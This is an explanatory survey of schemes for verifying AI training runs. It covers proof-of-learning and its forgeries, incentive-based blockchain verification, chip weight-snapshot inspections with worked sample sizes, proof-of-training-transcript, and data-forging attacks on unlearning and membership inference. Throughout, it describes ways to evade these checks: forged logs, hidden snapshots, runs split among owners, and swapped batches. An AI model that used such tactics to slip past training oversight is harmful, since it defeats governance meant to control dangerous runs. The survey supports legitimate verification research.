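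Every successful forgery described so far contains invalid steps that fall within the tolerance or are not selected for checking. A perfect test of validity would stop them all, but nobody knows how to build one. Fang and colleagues prove that, under a mild assumption about the noise, there is a smallest threshold for any desired rate of accepting honest steps. The proof does not give its value, which depends on the weights, hardware and software, and no one has a good enough model of the noise to calculate it. Some forgeries might fall within even the smallest workable threshold. To save computation, the verifier would also need a subset of segments whose validity guarantees that the rest are valid. Nobody has found a way to choose such a subset, and the size of individual updates is a poor guide because it ignores how the updates relate to each other.

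Precedence raises a harder theoretical problem. The paper calls a forging algorithm "c-cheap" if it produces valid logs with expected computation below c times that of honest training, for some c less than 1. The loss of a deep network has many low points, and many paths lead to each. Optimization theory has not settled whether a forger who knows one low point can use a shortcut to reach it from a fresh random start. A proof that no such shortcut exists would establish this part of the protocol's security, and a working example would refute it. Since neither is available, the paper concludes that robustness cannot at present be formally proved. It does show that if the computation used in honest training varies little, a c-cheap forger would tend to produce logs of a kind that honest training seldom yields, which might one day support a statistical test.

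Their attempts to find a shortcut failed. They took a new model, trained it for one step on each training image separately, and measured whether it came closer to the stolen weights. No image brought it closer, either at the start or after 200 epochs. Because the update from a batch is the average of the updates from its images, reordering the data is unlikely to help. When they synthesized new data, reducing the distance to the stolen weights tended to raise the ordinary training loss, and reducing the loss tended to increase the distance. An optimizer designed to combine past updates so as to approach the stolen weights did reduce the distance steadily, but after as much computation as honest training takes, the model was still far from them. The researchers believe that no method currently exists for producing valid logs with little computation. This is plausible, but they tested only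 three approaches on two image classifiers, so another approach might work.

For ownership disputes, they fall back on the original protocol's time stamp, which defeats a thief if the owner registers the log before the theft. But a dated hash of the weights would then be enough to show that the owner had the model first. A date helps little when the owner registered late, or when a customer wants to know whether a contractor did the work it charged for, so the training log matters more in those cases.

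### Making forgery unprofitable

In *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024) aim to ensure that a prover who cares only about money profits most by training honestly, rather than to detect every forgery. Their setting is a blockchain, a public ledger kept by many independent computers. On Bitcoin's ledger, computers compete to add the next block of entries by solving puzzles that have no other use. Zhao and colleagues would replace the puzzles with training tasks and pay a reward to the first prover who completes one.

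Each task comes with a dataset, settings and a random seed, derived from the previous block, that determines which examples go into each batch. The prover divides the run into stages and publishes a hash of the weights after each, and only then learns which stages the verifier has drawn at random. The verifier repeats those stages and requires an exact match. A forger therefore cannot use tiny updates to stay within a tolerance, or predict which stages will be checked. An old or stolen model would also fail, because its training did not follow the new seed.

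Let M be the cost of honest training, R the reward, and N the number of stages. In the simplest case, with no competing provers and R greater than M, the paper's main theorem says that honesty pays best if the number of tested stages is at least

2 · ln(N · R / M)

and no fewer than two. Suppose the reward is twice the cost. A run with 100 stages then needs 11 tests, and a run with 10,000 stages needs 20. So few are enough because a prover who skips one stage saves very little. With 100 stages it saves half a percent of the reward, and has an 11 percent chance of losing all of it. The result holds even if a cheat pays no fine beyond losing the reward.

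The weak point is the requirement for an exact match. Zhao and colleagues treat a stage as deterministic once the seed is fixed, which ignores the rounding differences between honest repeats. Unless prover and verifier can reproduce each other's arithmetic exactly, honest provers will fail, and adding a tolerance to prevent this would make the small-step attacks possible again. The guarantee also covers only provers who weigh the cost of training against the reward, and a developer that conceals a forbidden run has other reasons to cheat.

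Zhao and colleagues also consider verifiers who skip the checks. If the scheme deters nearly all cheating, a verifier that approves every log without checking it will almost never be wrong, and it avoids the work of checking. They call this the verifier's dilemma. Their solution is to have provers train some stages with one of two alternative seeds, which leaves the log valid, and to pay verifiers for finding these "flags". In simulations of the payments, a verifier earned the most by testing close to the intended number of stages. However, a prover can disguise a false stage as a flag, and a verifier that tests that stage will then catch it only half the time, so the number of tests in the formula doubles.

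### Comparing rival claims without the training data

The other substantial repair addresses the original problem of a stolen model. In *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* (USENIX Security Symposium, 2025), Chang, Jiang and colleagues argue that designers of such schemes have relied on intuition about what forgeries look like, and that simple tricks then broke the schemes. They report breaking one of the schemes that check only statistical features of the checkpoints so that the training data can stay private. Its designers had assumed that a thief would have at most about a tenth as much data as the owner. Chang and colleagues dropped that assumption, because owners often train on public datasets, and a slightly modified version of a known attack succeeded.

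Chang and colleagues also revive the attack that adds a loss term to pull a new model toward the stolen weights. Jia and colleagues had dismissed it because the forger would have to declare the term. Chang and colleagues reply that provers would in practice hand over their training algorithm as an executable program, where a hidden term is difficult to find.

Their own scheme rests on a feature shared by the attacks they model. In honest training the path of the weights depends on the data. A forger either steers the weights toward the stolen model whatever the data contain, or invents data that differ from the real kind. In both cases the checkpoints carry little genuine information about the data that supposedly produced them. The verifier tests for this in two steps:

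1. It takes a stretch of the logged checkpoints and constructs synthetic data that, with the prover's training program, lead along a similar path. Researchers developed this technique, trajectory matching, to compress large datasets into small ones.
2. It trains several new models on the synthetic data and measures their accuracy on real test examples. The claimant whose log yields the highest average accuracy wins.

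A log full of tiny steps along a straight line should yield useless synthetic data, even if the steps reproduce well. In the paper's experiments, the scheme distinguished owners from forgers under the attacks that had broken earlier schemes, and the gap between them was wider for larger models and more complex data. The researchers take this as a sign that the scheme could work for commercial models, although they tested it on classical networks and datasets.

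The supporting theory assumes that a thief can't do two things. The first is to find a training method that reaches the stolen weights without using them and takes less computation than the owner's. The second is to use less computation than an ordinary training step to find data that produce a chosen update, unless that update is the same for all data. The first assumption is close to the open question about shortcuts that Fang and colleagues identified, so the scheme assumes an answer to that question. The verifier must also be honest, hold some test data of the right kind, and do considerably more computation than in a simple spot check. Because the scheme ranks claimants against each other, it suits a court case between an owner and a thief, but if only the thief comes forward, there is no honest log to outscore the forged one.

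## How would weight snapshots logged by chips expose an undeclared training run?

Proof-of-learning relies on a log that the prover hands over, so it can't reveal a run that the prover never mentions. Shavit proposes that each specialized training chip occasionally record a fingerprint of the model it is training. The chip's owner would then have to account for every fingerprint with a training transcript. Large runs need thousands of these chips, so inspectors could examine only some of them and still probably include at least one from any large run.

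### From the chip to the transcript

Developers split a large model's weights across many chips because they don't fit into the memory of one. Each chip holds a shard of millions or billions of values and updates it after every gradient step, so its memory always contains a current piece of the model.

Shavit wants each chip's firmware, its built-in control software, to record the chip's shard of the model's weights. At every clock cycle, there is a small probability that the firmware briefly freezes the chip, copies the shard and computes a hash of the copy. The copy, or weight snapshot, goes into the owner's storage. The firmware either stores the hash in on-chip memory that only it can change or sends the hash, with the chip's digital signature, to a server that the verifier trusts. If the hash goes to a server, the chip resumes work only after the server confirms receipt. The verifier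 can later ask for the snapshot and check it against the hash.

If the snapshots came at fixed times, the owner could load harmless weights just before each one. The owner might also install firmware that logs nothing, which would leave inspectors with no record of what the chips had run. The chips must therefore run only firmware signed by the chipmaker, a mechanism Nvidia has used to limit cryptocurrency mining on some of its processors. The chipmaker would sign only versions that log, and the chips would have to block a return to older versions.

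A logged hash shows only that a chip once held certain numbers. For each hash, the owner must file the hashed transcript of the training run that produced the snapshot, and the verifier checks that the transcript leads to that snapshot. The owner must do this even for small, permitted runs, because the verifier can't tell from one chip's shard of the weights how large the model was or how long it had been training. Without transcripts, the verifier couldn't distinguish a forbidden run's snapshot from any other list of numbers.

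An owner could also leave the incriminating hashes out of its reports. Somebody with unlimited physical access to a chip can in principle defeat its protections, so remote reporting alone won't stop a determined state. Shavit relies on physical inspections, because most such attacks damage the chip in ways that are hard to hide. Inspectors would pick chips at random and either visit the data center or have the chips shipped to a neutral site. They would check each chip's serial number, compare its logged hashes with the owner's reports and look for tampering.

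Inspectors need a complete list of chips to choose from at random. An owner of 10,000 chips who declares 8,000 can train on the other 2,000 without any risk of inspection. Under the proposal, an international group of governments would therefore maintain a directory of chip owners. Tracking would start at the factories, because in 2023 fewer than two dozen plants worldwide could make suitable chips. If chips went missing on the way to a data center, whoever last held them would be responsible. Inspections also test whether the directory is accurate, since an owner who has secretly resold a chip can't produce it when inspectors ask for its serial number.

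Under this system, the owner of a forbidden run can file the true transcript, which reveals the violation, hide the snapshots and hope that no inspector examines one of the chips, or file a false transcript and hope that it passes. The system covers only chips that run the logging firmware, which leaves out older chips and, for now, chips that owners exempt for other work such as climate modelling.

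### How many chips must inspectors check?

Shavit measures the size of a run in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single additions or multiplications. His formula uses these quantities:

- H, the number of FLOP above which the rules apply
- C, the number of chips the owner has
- a, the FLOP that one chip can perform in a day
- T, the length of the run in days
- T_m, the monitoring period, or the number of days between rounds of inspection
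- f, the average number of snapshots per chip per day
- s, the number of chips that inspectors check in each round
- p, the desired probability of catching the run

A run of H FLOP that lasts T days needs at least H/(aT) chips, assuming they always work at full speed. A randomly chosen chip therefore belongs to the run with probability H/(aTC). It is useful as evidence only if it has logged a snapshot. Snapshots come at random moments, so their number follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability that a chip logs none in T_m days is e^(−f·T_m). The probability that one inspection exposes the run is the product of two factors:

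q = H/(aTC) · (1 − e^(−f·T_m))

All s inspections in a round miss the run with probability (1 − q)^s. There are T/T_m rounds during the run, so the whole series misses it with probability (1 − q)^(s·T/T_m). The verifier wants this to be at most 1 − p. Solving for s gives

s ≥ [log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)] · T_m/T

The derivation cautiously assumes that each chip has had only one monitoring period in which to log a snapshot, although a chip that has been training for months has had more. The hashes stay on the chip after the run ends, so a later inspection can still expose the run.

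Shavit applies the formula to several models, including Chinchilla, a 2022 language model that took 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP to train. He assumes that chips like Nvidia's H100, a common data-center chip, perform 10^15 FLOP per second, or 8.64 × 10^19 per day. The run then takes 6,667 chip-days, equivalent to slightly more than 18 chips working for a year. If the owner has 1,000 chips, a random one belongs to the run with a probability of 1.83 percent. With 0.1 snapshots per day and a 30-day monitoring period, a chip logs three snapshots per period on average and at least one with a probability of 95 percent. Multiplying the two probabilities gives q, about 0.0174. For a 90 percent chance of detection, log(0.1)/log(1 − 0.0174) gives about 132 inspections over the year, or 11 in each round.

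The caption of his table gives a period of 30 days, which could be the length of the run or of the monitoring period. The published figures match a 365-day run and a 30-day monitoring period. If the run took 30 days, the result would be 118 inspections a year.

Inspecting 132 of 1,000 chips is a lot of work, and the verifier must inspect about the same share when the owner has more chips. With 100,000 chips, the verifier needs 13,300 inspections, because the same 18 chips are hidden among a hundred times as many. The method becomes practical when the run uses a large share of the owner's chips.

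A snapshot from the first H FLOP of a run doesn't prove a violation, because the owner could legally have stopped there. Only later snapshots count, so the formula's guarantee applies to runs of at least 2H FLOP, which use at least another H after crossing the threshold. To catch a run of Chinchilla's size, the verifier has to set H at half of Chinchilla's compute, which raises the number of inspections from 132 to 264. Shavit suggests that missing smaller violations may not matter much, since models improve slowly with added computation. A verifier who wants to stop a run before it crosses the legal limit would have to lower the threshold further and inspect continuously.

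### What the formula gives for present-day runs

The research organization Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the most of any run it knows of. Shavit did not calculate how many inspections a run of that size would require, but his formula gives a number if we assume H = 5 × 10^26, ten million H100-class chips, a 365-day run, and the same snapshot rate, monitoring period and detection probability as before. The run then takes 5.79 million chip-days, or about 15,900 chips for a year. Those chips are 0.16 percent of the total, and q is 0.0015. The verifier needs about 1,500 inspections a year, or roughly one for every 6,500 chips.

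When the run uses only a small part of the fleet, the formula reduces to a rule of thumb for these settings:

inspections per year ≈ 2.4 × (FLOP the whole fleet can perform in a year) / H

Faster chips therefore increase the number of inspections as much as additional chips do, because fewer of them suffice for the forbidden run. Smaller runs also increase it. The next table, which is again arithmetic from the formula, shows both effects for ten million chips:

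| Threshold H | Inspections per year, H100-class chips | Inspections per year, chips three times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 1,500 | 4,600 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 7,600 | 23,000 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 76,000 | 229,000 |

Ten million is a low figure for the whole world. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts total capacity at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, and The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* dates that data to January 2026. This raises the number of inspections from 1,500 to about 2,300. The formula works with H100-equivalents because its result depends on the fleet's total capacity and hardly at all on the number of chips.

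According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has increased about 2.5-fold per year since 2024. If the total stock grows at the same rate, a fixed threshold will require 2.5 times as many inspections each year as the year before. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has grown faster, about fivefold per year since 2020, so the largest runs should become easier to find as long as that continues. Shavit likewise expected runs near the frontier to remain detectable with few inspections. But better training methods reduce the computation needed for a given capability, so the threshold in a rule aimed at a particular danger would have to fall over time.

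The formula overestimates the number of inspections needed because it assumes that chips always work at full speed. Based on vague public statements by xAI, Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours, or 10.25 million chip-days, which is 1.8 times as many as full speed would require. The extra chip time leaves more snapshots, so at that efficiency a threshold of 5 × 10^26 FLOP needs about 860 inspections a year instead of 1,500. But to catch a run of exactly Grok 4's size, the verifier would have to halve the threshold, which brings the number back up to about 1,700.

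Auditing a single developer takes fewer inspections. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025. If inspectors could sample only those chips, about 265 inspections a year would give a 90 percent chance of detection at the 5 × 10^26 threshold. But OpenAI rents nearly all of its chips, so a directory of owners would lead inspectors to cloud companies such as Microsoft and Oracle. These companies would need a way to get transcripts from their customers, who have the most to lose from sharing them.

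### Can an evader spread the run out?

A company that wants to avoid inspection might train on a few chips for a long time, so that a random sample rarely includes one of them. Shavit calculated how much this would help. Let b be the share of the owner's chips that the original run uses, and s the number of inspections over its original length. If the owner stretches the run to k times that length on 1/k as many chips, the probability of detection becomes

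1 − (1 − b/k)^(k·s)

This version assumes that every chip in the run has logged a snapshot. Halving the number of chips halves the chance that any one inspection finds the run, but the run then takes twice as long, so there are twice as many inspections. In the Chinchilla example, using fewer chips for longer can't lower the detection probability from 90 percent to below 89.8 percent. If the original run used a fifth of the owner's chips, making it take a hundred times as long would lower the probability to about 87 percent, but that delay would be impractical.

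Using many chips briefly, so that some finish before logging a snapshot, makes detection more likely. Training Chinchilla in 30 days takes 222 chips, of which about 211 would log at least one snapshot. Training it in 15 days takes 444 chips, of which about 345 (78 percent) would. The expected total is 667 snapshots in both cases, because it depends only on the total chip time. The shorter run spreads them over more chips, and inspectors need to find only one of those chips. The published proof drops a logarithm from a derivative, but the theorem is correct, because (1 − e^(−f·t))/t falls as t grows.

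Splitting the run among several owners works better for the evader. If ten companies with 1,000 chips each contribute equally to a run of Chinchilla's size, and the verifier audits one of them with the usual 132 inspections a year, the chance of detection drops from 90 percent to about 20 percent. A government that wanted to evade a treaty could order its companies to do this. Shavit proposes that an international verifier treat all owners as one and sample from the world's stock of chips. This takes far more inspections, so it is realistic only for the largest runs.

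### How many inspectors would a worldwide regime need?

Shavit estimates the staff needed to detect a training run of about 10^25 FLOP anywhere in the world. He assumes there are ten million chips, more than five times the global stock of 2022, each three times as fast as an H100. He calculates that about 232,000 chip inspections a year would give a 90 percent chance of finding the run within 30 days of its end. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, this would take about 232 inspectors. By comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which verifies that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, had 280 active inspectors in 2021.

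The estimate depends heavily on how long each inspection takes. A thousand chips a year is about four per working day. That seems feasible for reading a serial number and a log, especially if owners ship the chips to a central site, but a careful examination for tampering could take much longer. The 232 inspectors also don't include the people who would check the transcripts.

This estimate assumes a fleet with the capacity of 30 million H100s. The actual stock passed half of that by January 2026, and Epoch AI reports that capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, a rate at which it would reach 30 million during 2026. Two more years of 2.5-fold annual growth would raise the requirement to about 1,450 inspectors. A higher compute threshold would reduce the number needed. The current threshold of 10^25 FLOP is no longer near the frontier. Epoch AI puts Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early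 2025, at 3.4 × 10^25, about a fifteenth of Grok 4. With a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and the rest of Shavit's assumptions, 23 inspectors would be enough. Epoch AI projects that about 30 notable models will exceed that threshold by the start of 2027.

### Proof-of-training-transcript

Finding a snapshot from a forbidden run achieves nothing if the owner can explain it with a false transcript. The purpose of proof-of-training-transcript, Shavit's stricter goal, is to rule this out. Such a protocol consists of rules R that the prover follows while training and reporting, and a test V that the verifier applies. The transcript is T = {M, D, W}, where M stands for the settings and random seed, D for the batches in order, and W for the checkpoints. For the weights W_t that the run produced, the test must accept a true transcript almost always:

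Pr[V(T, W_t) accepts] > 1 − δ1

A spoof is a transcript T′ that differs substantially from the true one, meaning that either turning the true data D into the false data takes at least δ3 insertions and deletions of examples, or the settings differ by at least δ4 on some agreed scale. The protocol is "F-hard" if no method that takes less than F computing time can turn the true transcript into a spoof that passes the test with probability above 1 − δ2. It is "J-efficient" if the test takes at most J computing time. The verifier wants J to be small and F to be more computing time than any prover would use.

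In this definition, δ2 is the minimum probability of rejecting any spoof that a prover has the resources to make, so it resembles the deterrence factor of a covert adversary. If inspectors have a 90 percent chance of finding a snapshot from a forbidden run, and the test has an 80 percent chance of rejecting the false transcript that comes with it, the chance of detecting the violation is 72 percent. Shavit's appendix gives the final confidence as 1 − p − δ2, which makes sense only if p and δ2 are instead probabilities of failure. The 72 percent is the chance of catching an owner who cheats, so calculating the chance that an owner who passes is innocent also requires an estimate of how likely the owner was to cheat.

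Shavit thinks this is strictly harder than proof-of-learning. A thief must invent a path to the finished weights, whereas a company that trained the model has every genuine checkpoint. Suppose the forbidden data went into steps 301 to 400 of the 1,000-step run. The company can report all eleven checkpoints truthfully and only has to find a hundred harmless-looking batches that lead from W_300 to somewhere near W_400. The other nine segments will reproduce, and the random starting weights will pass any statistical test because they are real.

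The cheater may also be willing to use more compute than the original run did, so defences that only make forgery take as much compute as honest training don't help. Shavit had no protocol that met his definition, so the chain from chips to inspectors was missing a component.

He does point out that the verifier has an advantage because the prover must commit to its transcript before it knows which tests the verifier will run. The verifier can therefore collect tests in secret, much as the IAEA keeps some of its detection methods secret. A cautious prover might then decide not to risk a forgery even if no single test is reliable. This works best against a company that can't examine the verifier's software. It is more doubtful between rival states, because a prover that loads its most valuable model into a shared facility will probably want to inspect every program that runs there.

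Rules for how training starts can also prevent a company from disguising a large run as several smaller ones. Without such rules, a company could report one run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP as ten runs of a tenth that size, each starting from the previous run's final weights. Shavit would require every run to generate its initial weights from a short seed and a known random number generator, so that the verifier can regenerate them. A company couldn't pass off trained weights as initial ones, because it couldn't find a short seed that produces them. Taken literally, the rule also means that a developer who continues training an existing model has to report the model's whole training history as one run.

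### Committing to the data before the run

The most promising safeguard in the proposal is to fix the data in advance. At the start of training, the chip's firmware would log a hash of the settings and the planned batches. This log entry would show that the prover chose both before the chip logged any snapshot of the run.

Suppose the company wants to replace the forbidden batches in steps 301 to 400. It can search for substitutes only after training has given it W_300 and W_400, and by then its commitment to the batches is already in the log. If it committed to the forbidden batches, the transcript will reveal them. If it committed to harmless ones but trained on the forbidden ones, repeating the segment will produce weights that differ from W_400. The company also doesn't know at which step the firmware will take a snapshot, so it can't train honestly just for that moment.

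Precommitment covers only what the prover can specify in advance. Developers of large models sometimes change the data or learning rate during a run, and they would have to log a new commitment each time. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts at a task, so the training data doesn't exist until the run produces it. Shavit saw no obvious way to extend the method to that case.

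### When the inspector has only one shard

Jia and colleagues' verifier starts with the complete model, but an inspector who examines one chip has only the hash of one shard, which might be a thousandth of the weights. The prover could therefore invent a different model that contains the same shard and file a transcript for that model.

Shavit argues informally that this is about as hard as forging a transcript for the whole model. He considers several ways to do it:

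- The prover could treat the shard as a small network of its own and invent a training history for it. It would have no true transcript of such a network to start from, so it would face the same task as a thief in proof-of-learning.
- It could keep the true history of the shard and replace the data. The false data would have to send exactly the right inputs and gradients to the shard at every step, and the loss would have to be a reasonable one that declines during training.
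- It could invent the layers around the shard. These layers would need plausible training histories too, while also producing the inputs and gradients that the shard received.

The argument assumes that the shard contains weights from more than one layer, which depends on how the developer divides the model. Its comparison with proof-of-learning is also less reassuring than it may have seemed in 2023, because forgers have passed that protocol's checks with a small fraction of the original computation. The other two routes look difficult, since the prover has to satisfy many constraints at once, but nobody has proved that they are.

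The verifier can reduce this freedom by inspecting more chips from the same run. The same transcript must then fit shards from different parts of the model, and snapshots that one chip took at different times. When inspectors have a 90 percent chance of detecting a run at the threshold, they find on average about 2.3 chips that hold evidence of it, and usually more for larger runs. In a dispute, they could also demand to see more of the chips that the transcript lists as part of the run.

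### Checking transcripts on a neutral cluster

The verifier's tests would run on the trusted cluster. The verifier must be sure that the cluster computes correctly, and the prover that its data can't leak out and that the cluster has no permanent storage where a copy could remain. A third party could run the cluster, or the two sides could supervise it together. Shavit also suggests a separate cluster for each type of training chip, so that hardware differences don't make honest transcripts fail.

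The prover may have to disclose the distance between successive checkpoints along with its hashed transcripts, which helps the verifier decide which segments to test. A cryptographic proof could confirm these distances without revealing the weights. After inspecting its sample of chips, the verifier picks the segments, and the prover loads those segments' files into the cluster.

Suppose a chip logged the hash of its weight snapshot at step 437 of the 1,000-step run, and the prover kept the snapshot itself. The snapshot the prover supplies must match the logged hash exactly, which confirms that it is the right one. The cluster loads W_400, repeats the next 37 steps with the same batches, and compares the chip's shard of the result with the snapshot, allowing a small tolerance for hardware noise. The verifier will also test earlier segments of the run, because a match at step 437 doesn't verify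 how the model reached W_400.

If any test fails, an investigation follows. Otherwise, the verifier can use the same cluster to check whether the training complied with the rules, by drawing a random sample of the training data, examining the settings, or testing the finished model for dangerous capabilities.

Shavit describes a cluster for small amounts of training, but even a small share of a frontier run takes a lot of compute. Repeating 1 percent of a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP takes about 58,000 H100-days at full speed. Finishing within a month would require about 1,900 H100s, and a regime that covers several developers would need to do this repeatedly. Both sides would have to trust all of those chips and the network that links them.

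Shavit therefore looks for ways to avoid repeating the training on the neutral cluster. The verifier could ask the prover for details that are easy to supply only with an authentic transcript, such as a series of checkpoints between two reported ones, each with a lower loss than the last. The prover would recompute these in its own data center, and the neutral cluster would only check the answers. The cluster could then be much smaller, but the prover's data center would have a larger role, and the verifier would need questions that a forger can't answer. Shavit suggests this as a research direction and does not specify such questions.

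The ongoing overhead comes from pausing for snapshots and checkpoints, storing transcripts until inspectors are finished with them, and running the tests. A single checkpoint of a large model can take up terabytes. Shavit expects all three kinds of overhead to grow in proportion to the amount of training, and thinks developers would accept an overhead of 1 percent much more readily than one of 20 percent. He also warns that the strictest possible checks could backfire, because the history of arms control suggests that strict verification can make states less likely to comply.

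## Can a verifier check which data a model was trained on?

A company that wants to hide some of its training data can keep its genuine checkpoints and look for other data that leads from each one to the next. Researchers call this data forging. The problem first came up in work on deletion requests. European data protection law lets people ask a company to erase their data, and a model trained on that data may then have to "unlearn" it. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, concluded that an outsider cannot confirm this unlearning from the weights or from a log of checkpoints.

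### Different data, same update

Data affects an update only through the gradient averaged over the batch, and different batches can have the same average. In the two-weight network from the worked example, the first batch was x = 1, y = 6, and its gradient was (−8, −4). The batch x = 2, y = 6 has the same gradient, because the network's output is 4, so e = −2, and the two parts of the gradient are −2 × 2 × 2 = −8 and −2 × 1 × 2 = −4. A prover could swap one batch for the other in the log, leave every checkpoint as it was, and pass with zero error. A verifier could detect the swap only by looking at the data itself, where y is three times x when it should be about six times x.

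Thudi and colleagues show that large batches make such swaps easier. Suppose the b examples in a batch are independent draws from one source, and the updates from single examples have total variance σ². The probability that the batch's average update lies further than ε from the overall average is then at most

σ² / (b · ε²)

Two batches within ε of the overall average are within 2ε of each other, so the prover can swap them if the verifier tolerates an error of 2ε. Making the batches ten times larger shrinks the bound tenfold. The paper derives an existence result from this. If a forger can choose the batch size and draw unlimited new examples, then for any tolerance above zero, almost every dataset is part of a larger one that can be forged using an entirely different dataset.

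The researchers also tested this by training LeNet5 on MNIST, a standard dataset with 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, and picking steps whose batch contained an example they wanted to remove. For each step, their program drew many random batches from the remaining data, computed the update from each, and kept the batch whose result came closest to the next checkpoint. With batches of 1,000, the distance was about 10^−6. Even when the program could choose from only 1,000 images, the distance stayed below 10^−4. Each candidate batch requires one gradient computation, and the forger has to repeat the search for every epoch in which the example occurs.

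Choi and colleagues report that Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri (2022) likewise forged transcripts for small networks to support false claims about the training set. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* applies the method to membership inference, a statistical test used to estimate whether a model's training data included a given example. An owner accused on the basis of such a test can produce a forged log that omits the example, which the paper calls a proof of repudiation. The paper concludes that the accuser could not rely on the test in court.

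### How much error should the verifier accept?

*zkUnlearner* (2025) distinguishes exact forgery, in which the two gradients are equal, from approximate forgery, in which they differ slightly. All the forgeries in these experiments were approximate, so they succeed only if the verifier accepts some error.

In *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023), Baluta and four co-authors considered a verifier that accepts no error. They derived efficiently checkable conditions under which no other set of examples can produce the update at a given checkpoint. Every checkpoint they sampled met these conditions, including some that the earlier methods had classed as forgeable. They attributed the contradiction to differences in definition, and found that the small errors the earlier work had accepted grow during further training until the final models differ noticeably. In a talk on the paper,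 Baluta proposed using the test in lawsuits where artists claim that a company trained on their work.

A verifier can demand zero error only if honest provers can achieve it. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, a study from IBM Research and Trinity College Dublin, measured how far honest repeats of a single training step differ. These were the largest distances for LeNet on MNIST, using two Nvidia processors, an RTX 4090 and a Tesla V100:

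| How the verifier repeated the step | Largest honest error |
|---|---|
| Same processor model | 10^−8 |
| Other processor model | 10^−7 |
| Same model, deterministic software | 0 |
| Other model, deterministic software | 10^−6 |
| 16-bit arithmetic (float16) | 9 × 10^−6 |
| 16-bit arithmetic (bfloat16) | 7 × 10^−5 |

Thudi and colleagues' best forgeries have an error of about 10^−6, so they would fail a threshold of 10^−8, which is about a hundred times smaller. But a verifier who sets that threshold after testing on an RTX 4090 will also reject an honest prover who trained on a V100. If the verifier raises the threshold to 10^−6 to avoid this, the forgeries are borderline.

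Suliman and colleagues then ran the published forging methods on their own models. When the forger had to replace every example in a batch, its errors were at least 10,000 times larger than the honest ones with 32-bit or float16 arithmetic, and at least 100 times larger with bfloat16. When it had to replace only one example, its errors ranged from about ten times the honest error to nearly 100,000 times, depending on the example and the stage of training, but with bfloat16 and batches of 100, some were no larger than the honest error. Examples that the model already predicts well are the easiest to replace, because they contribute little to the gradient. An owner who wants to hide an example must replace it in every epoch, including early ones when the model still predicts it badly.

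The study concludes that a well-informed verifier can detect the existing attacks. That holds when an attacker replaces whole batches, but a single replaced example in a large batch is much harder to detect, particularly with the 16-bit formats that developers use to speed up training. The largest model tested had 5.7 million weights, and the reported errors are for single training steps. A verifier that repeats a thousand steps between two checkpoints has to tolerate more noise.

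Better forgeries may also exist, because the attacks choose replacements from a fixed dataset. Suliman and colleagues asked whether invented examples could produce exactly the right gradient. They prove that this is impossible for a batch of one in a fully connected classifier, where each unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer. The result depends on bias terms, which are weights added to a unit's input. The gradient for a bias is the error at that unit, and the gradient for an ordinary weight is the error times the input, so dividing the second by the first gives the input. The two-weight network has no bias terms, so the result does not apply to it.

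For larger batches, exact forgeries do exist. If an image has d pixel values and the first hidden layer has d1 units, there are infinitely many ways to alter a batch of b images without changing its gradient whenever

d · b > d1 · (d + b)

An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so with 100 hidden units this holds for batches of 115 or more. The researchers constructed such batches for a smaller network, with an error of about 10^−7. However, the altered pixels can take any value, while pixels in real images must be whole numbers from 0 to 255. Nobody knows an efficient way to find a forgery that meets this restriction, and the paper conjectures that there may be none. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) derives bounds on the size of the set of forging data, both when the forger replaces only the unwanted example and when the forger replaces the entire batch.

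### What proof-of-training-data requires

Comparing errors works only for the steps that the verifier repeats, and a single forbidden example could be in any of them. Choi and colleagues therefore looked for tests cheap enough to apply to every segment, and for training rules that stop a prover from choosing data after the fact. They define their goal as follows. An honest prover trains on data D\* with settings M\* and obtains the final weights W\* and a list of checkpoints J\*. The verifier V must accept the truth almost always:

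Pr[V(D\*, M\*, J\*, W\*) accepts] ≥ 1 − δ1

It must also reject any false report (D, M, J) with D ≠ D\* that a prover could feasibly compute:

Pr[V(D, M, J, W\*) rejects] ≥ 1 − δ2

δ1 and δ2 must both be well below one half. Unlike Shavit's proof-of-training-transcript, the definition does not require the reported settings to be true. It does cover provers who spend more on a forgery than on the original run.

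Taken literally, D ≠ D\* includes a change to one example, and the authors concede that no efficient test will catch that. They aim to catch provers who misreport a substantial share of the data. They also don't prove that their protocol resists every feasible forgery, and instead consider four kinds of attack:

- **Non-uniqueness:** the prover finds different data that really would lead to the same final weights if somebody trained on it.
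- **Data subtraction:** the prover trains on only part of the data it reports.
- **Data addition:** the prover trains on the reported data and on other data as well.
- **Gluing:** the prover joins checkpoints from two runs and reports them as one, which hides whatever data went into the second run before the join.

### A seed computed from the data

Against non-uniqueness, the protocol takes two choices away from the prover, the initial weights and the order of the data. Both must come from a random seed s that the prover computes from the dataset itself. Let d_1 to d_a be the examples, H a hash function, and ∘ the joining of two strings end to end. Then

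s = H(H(d_1) ∘ H(d_2) ∘ … ∘ H(d_a) ∘ s_rand)

Two public programs turn s into the initial weights and a shuffled order for the examples. The prover sets aside the last examples in that order as a validation set and must not train on them. The verifier can recompute everything from the hashes of the examples, without seeing the examples.

Suppose, as before, that the company trained on forbidden data in steps 301 to 400 and has found harmless batches that lead from W_300 to W_400. If it reports those batches instead, the dataset changes, and so does the seed. The new seed scatters the harmless examples over the whole run and requires different initial weights, so the company's real W_0 no longer fits the report. Changing a single comma in one document has the same effect. The company can't tailor the substitutes to their new positions either, because any edit changes the seed and moves them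 again. Shavit's proposal achieves something similar with a chip that logs a hash of the planned batches before training starts. A seed bound to the data needs no special chip, because the order in which the model was trained on the data serves as the commitment.

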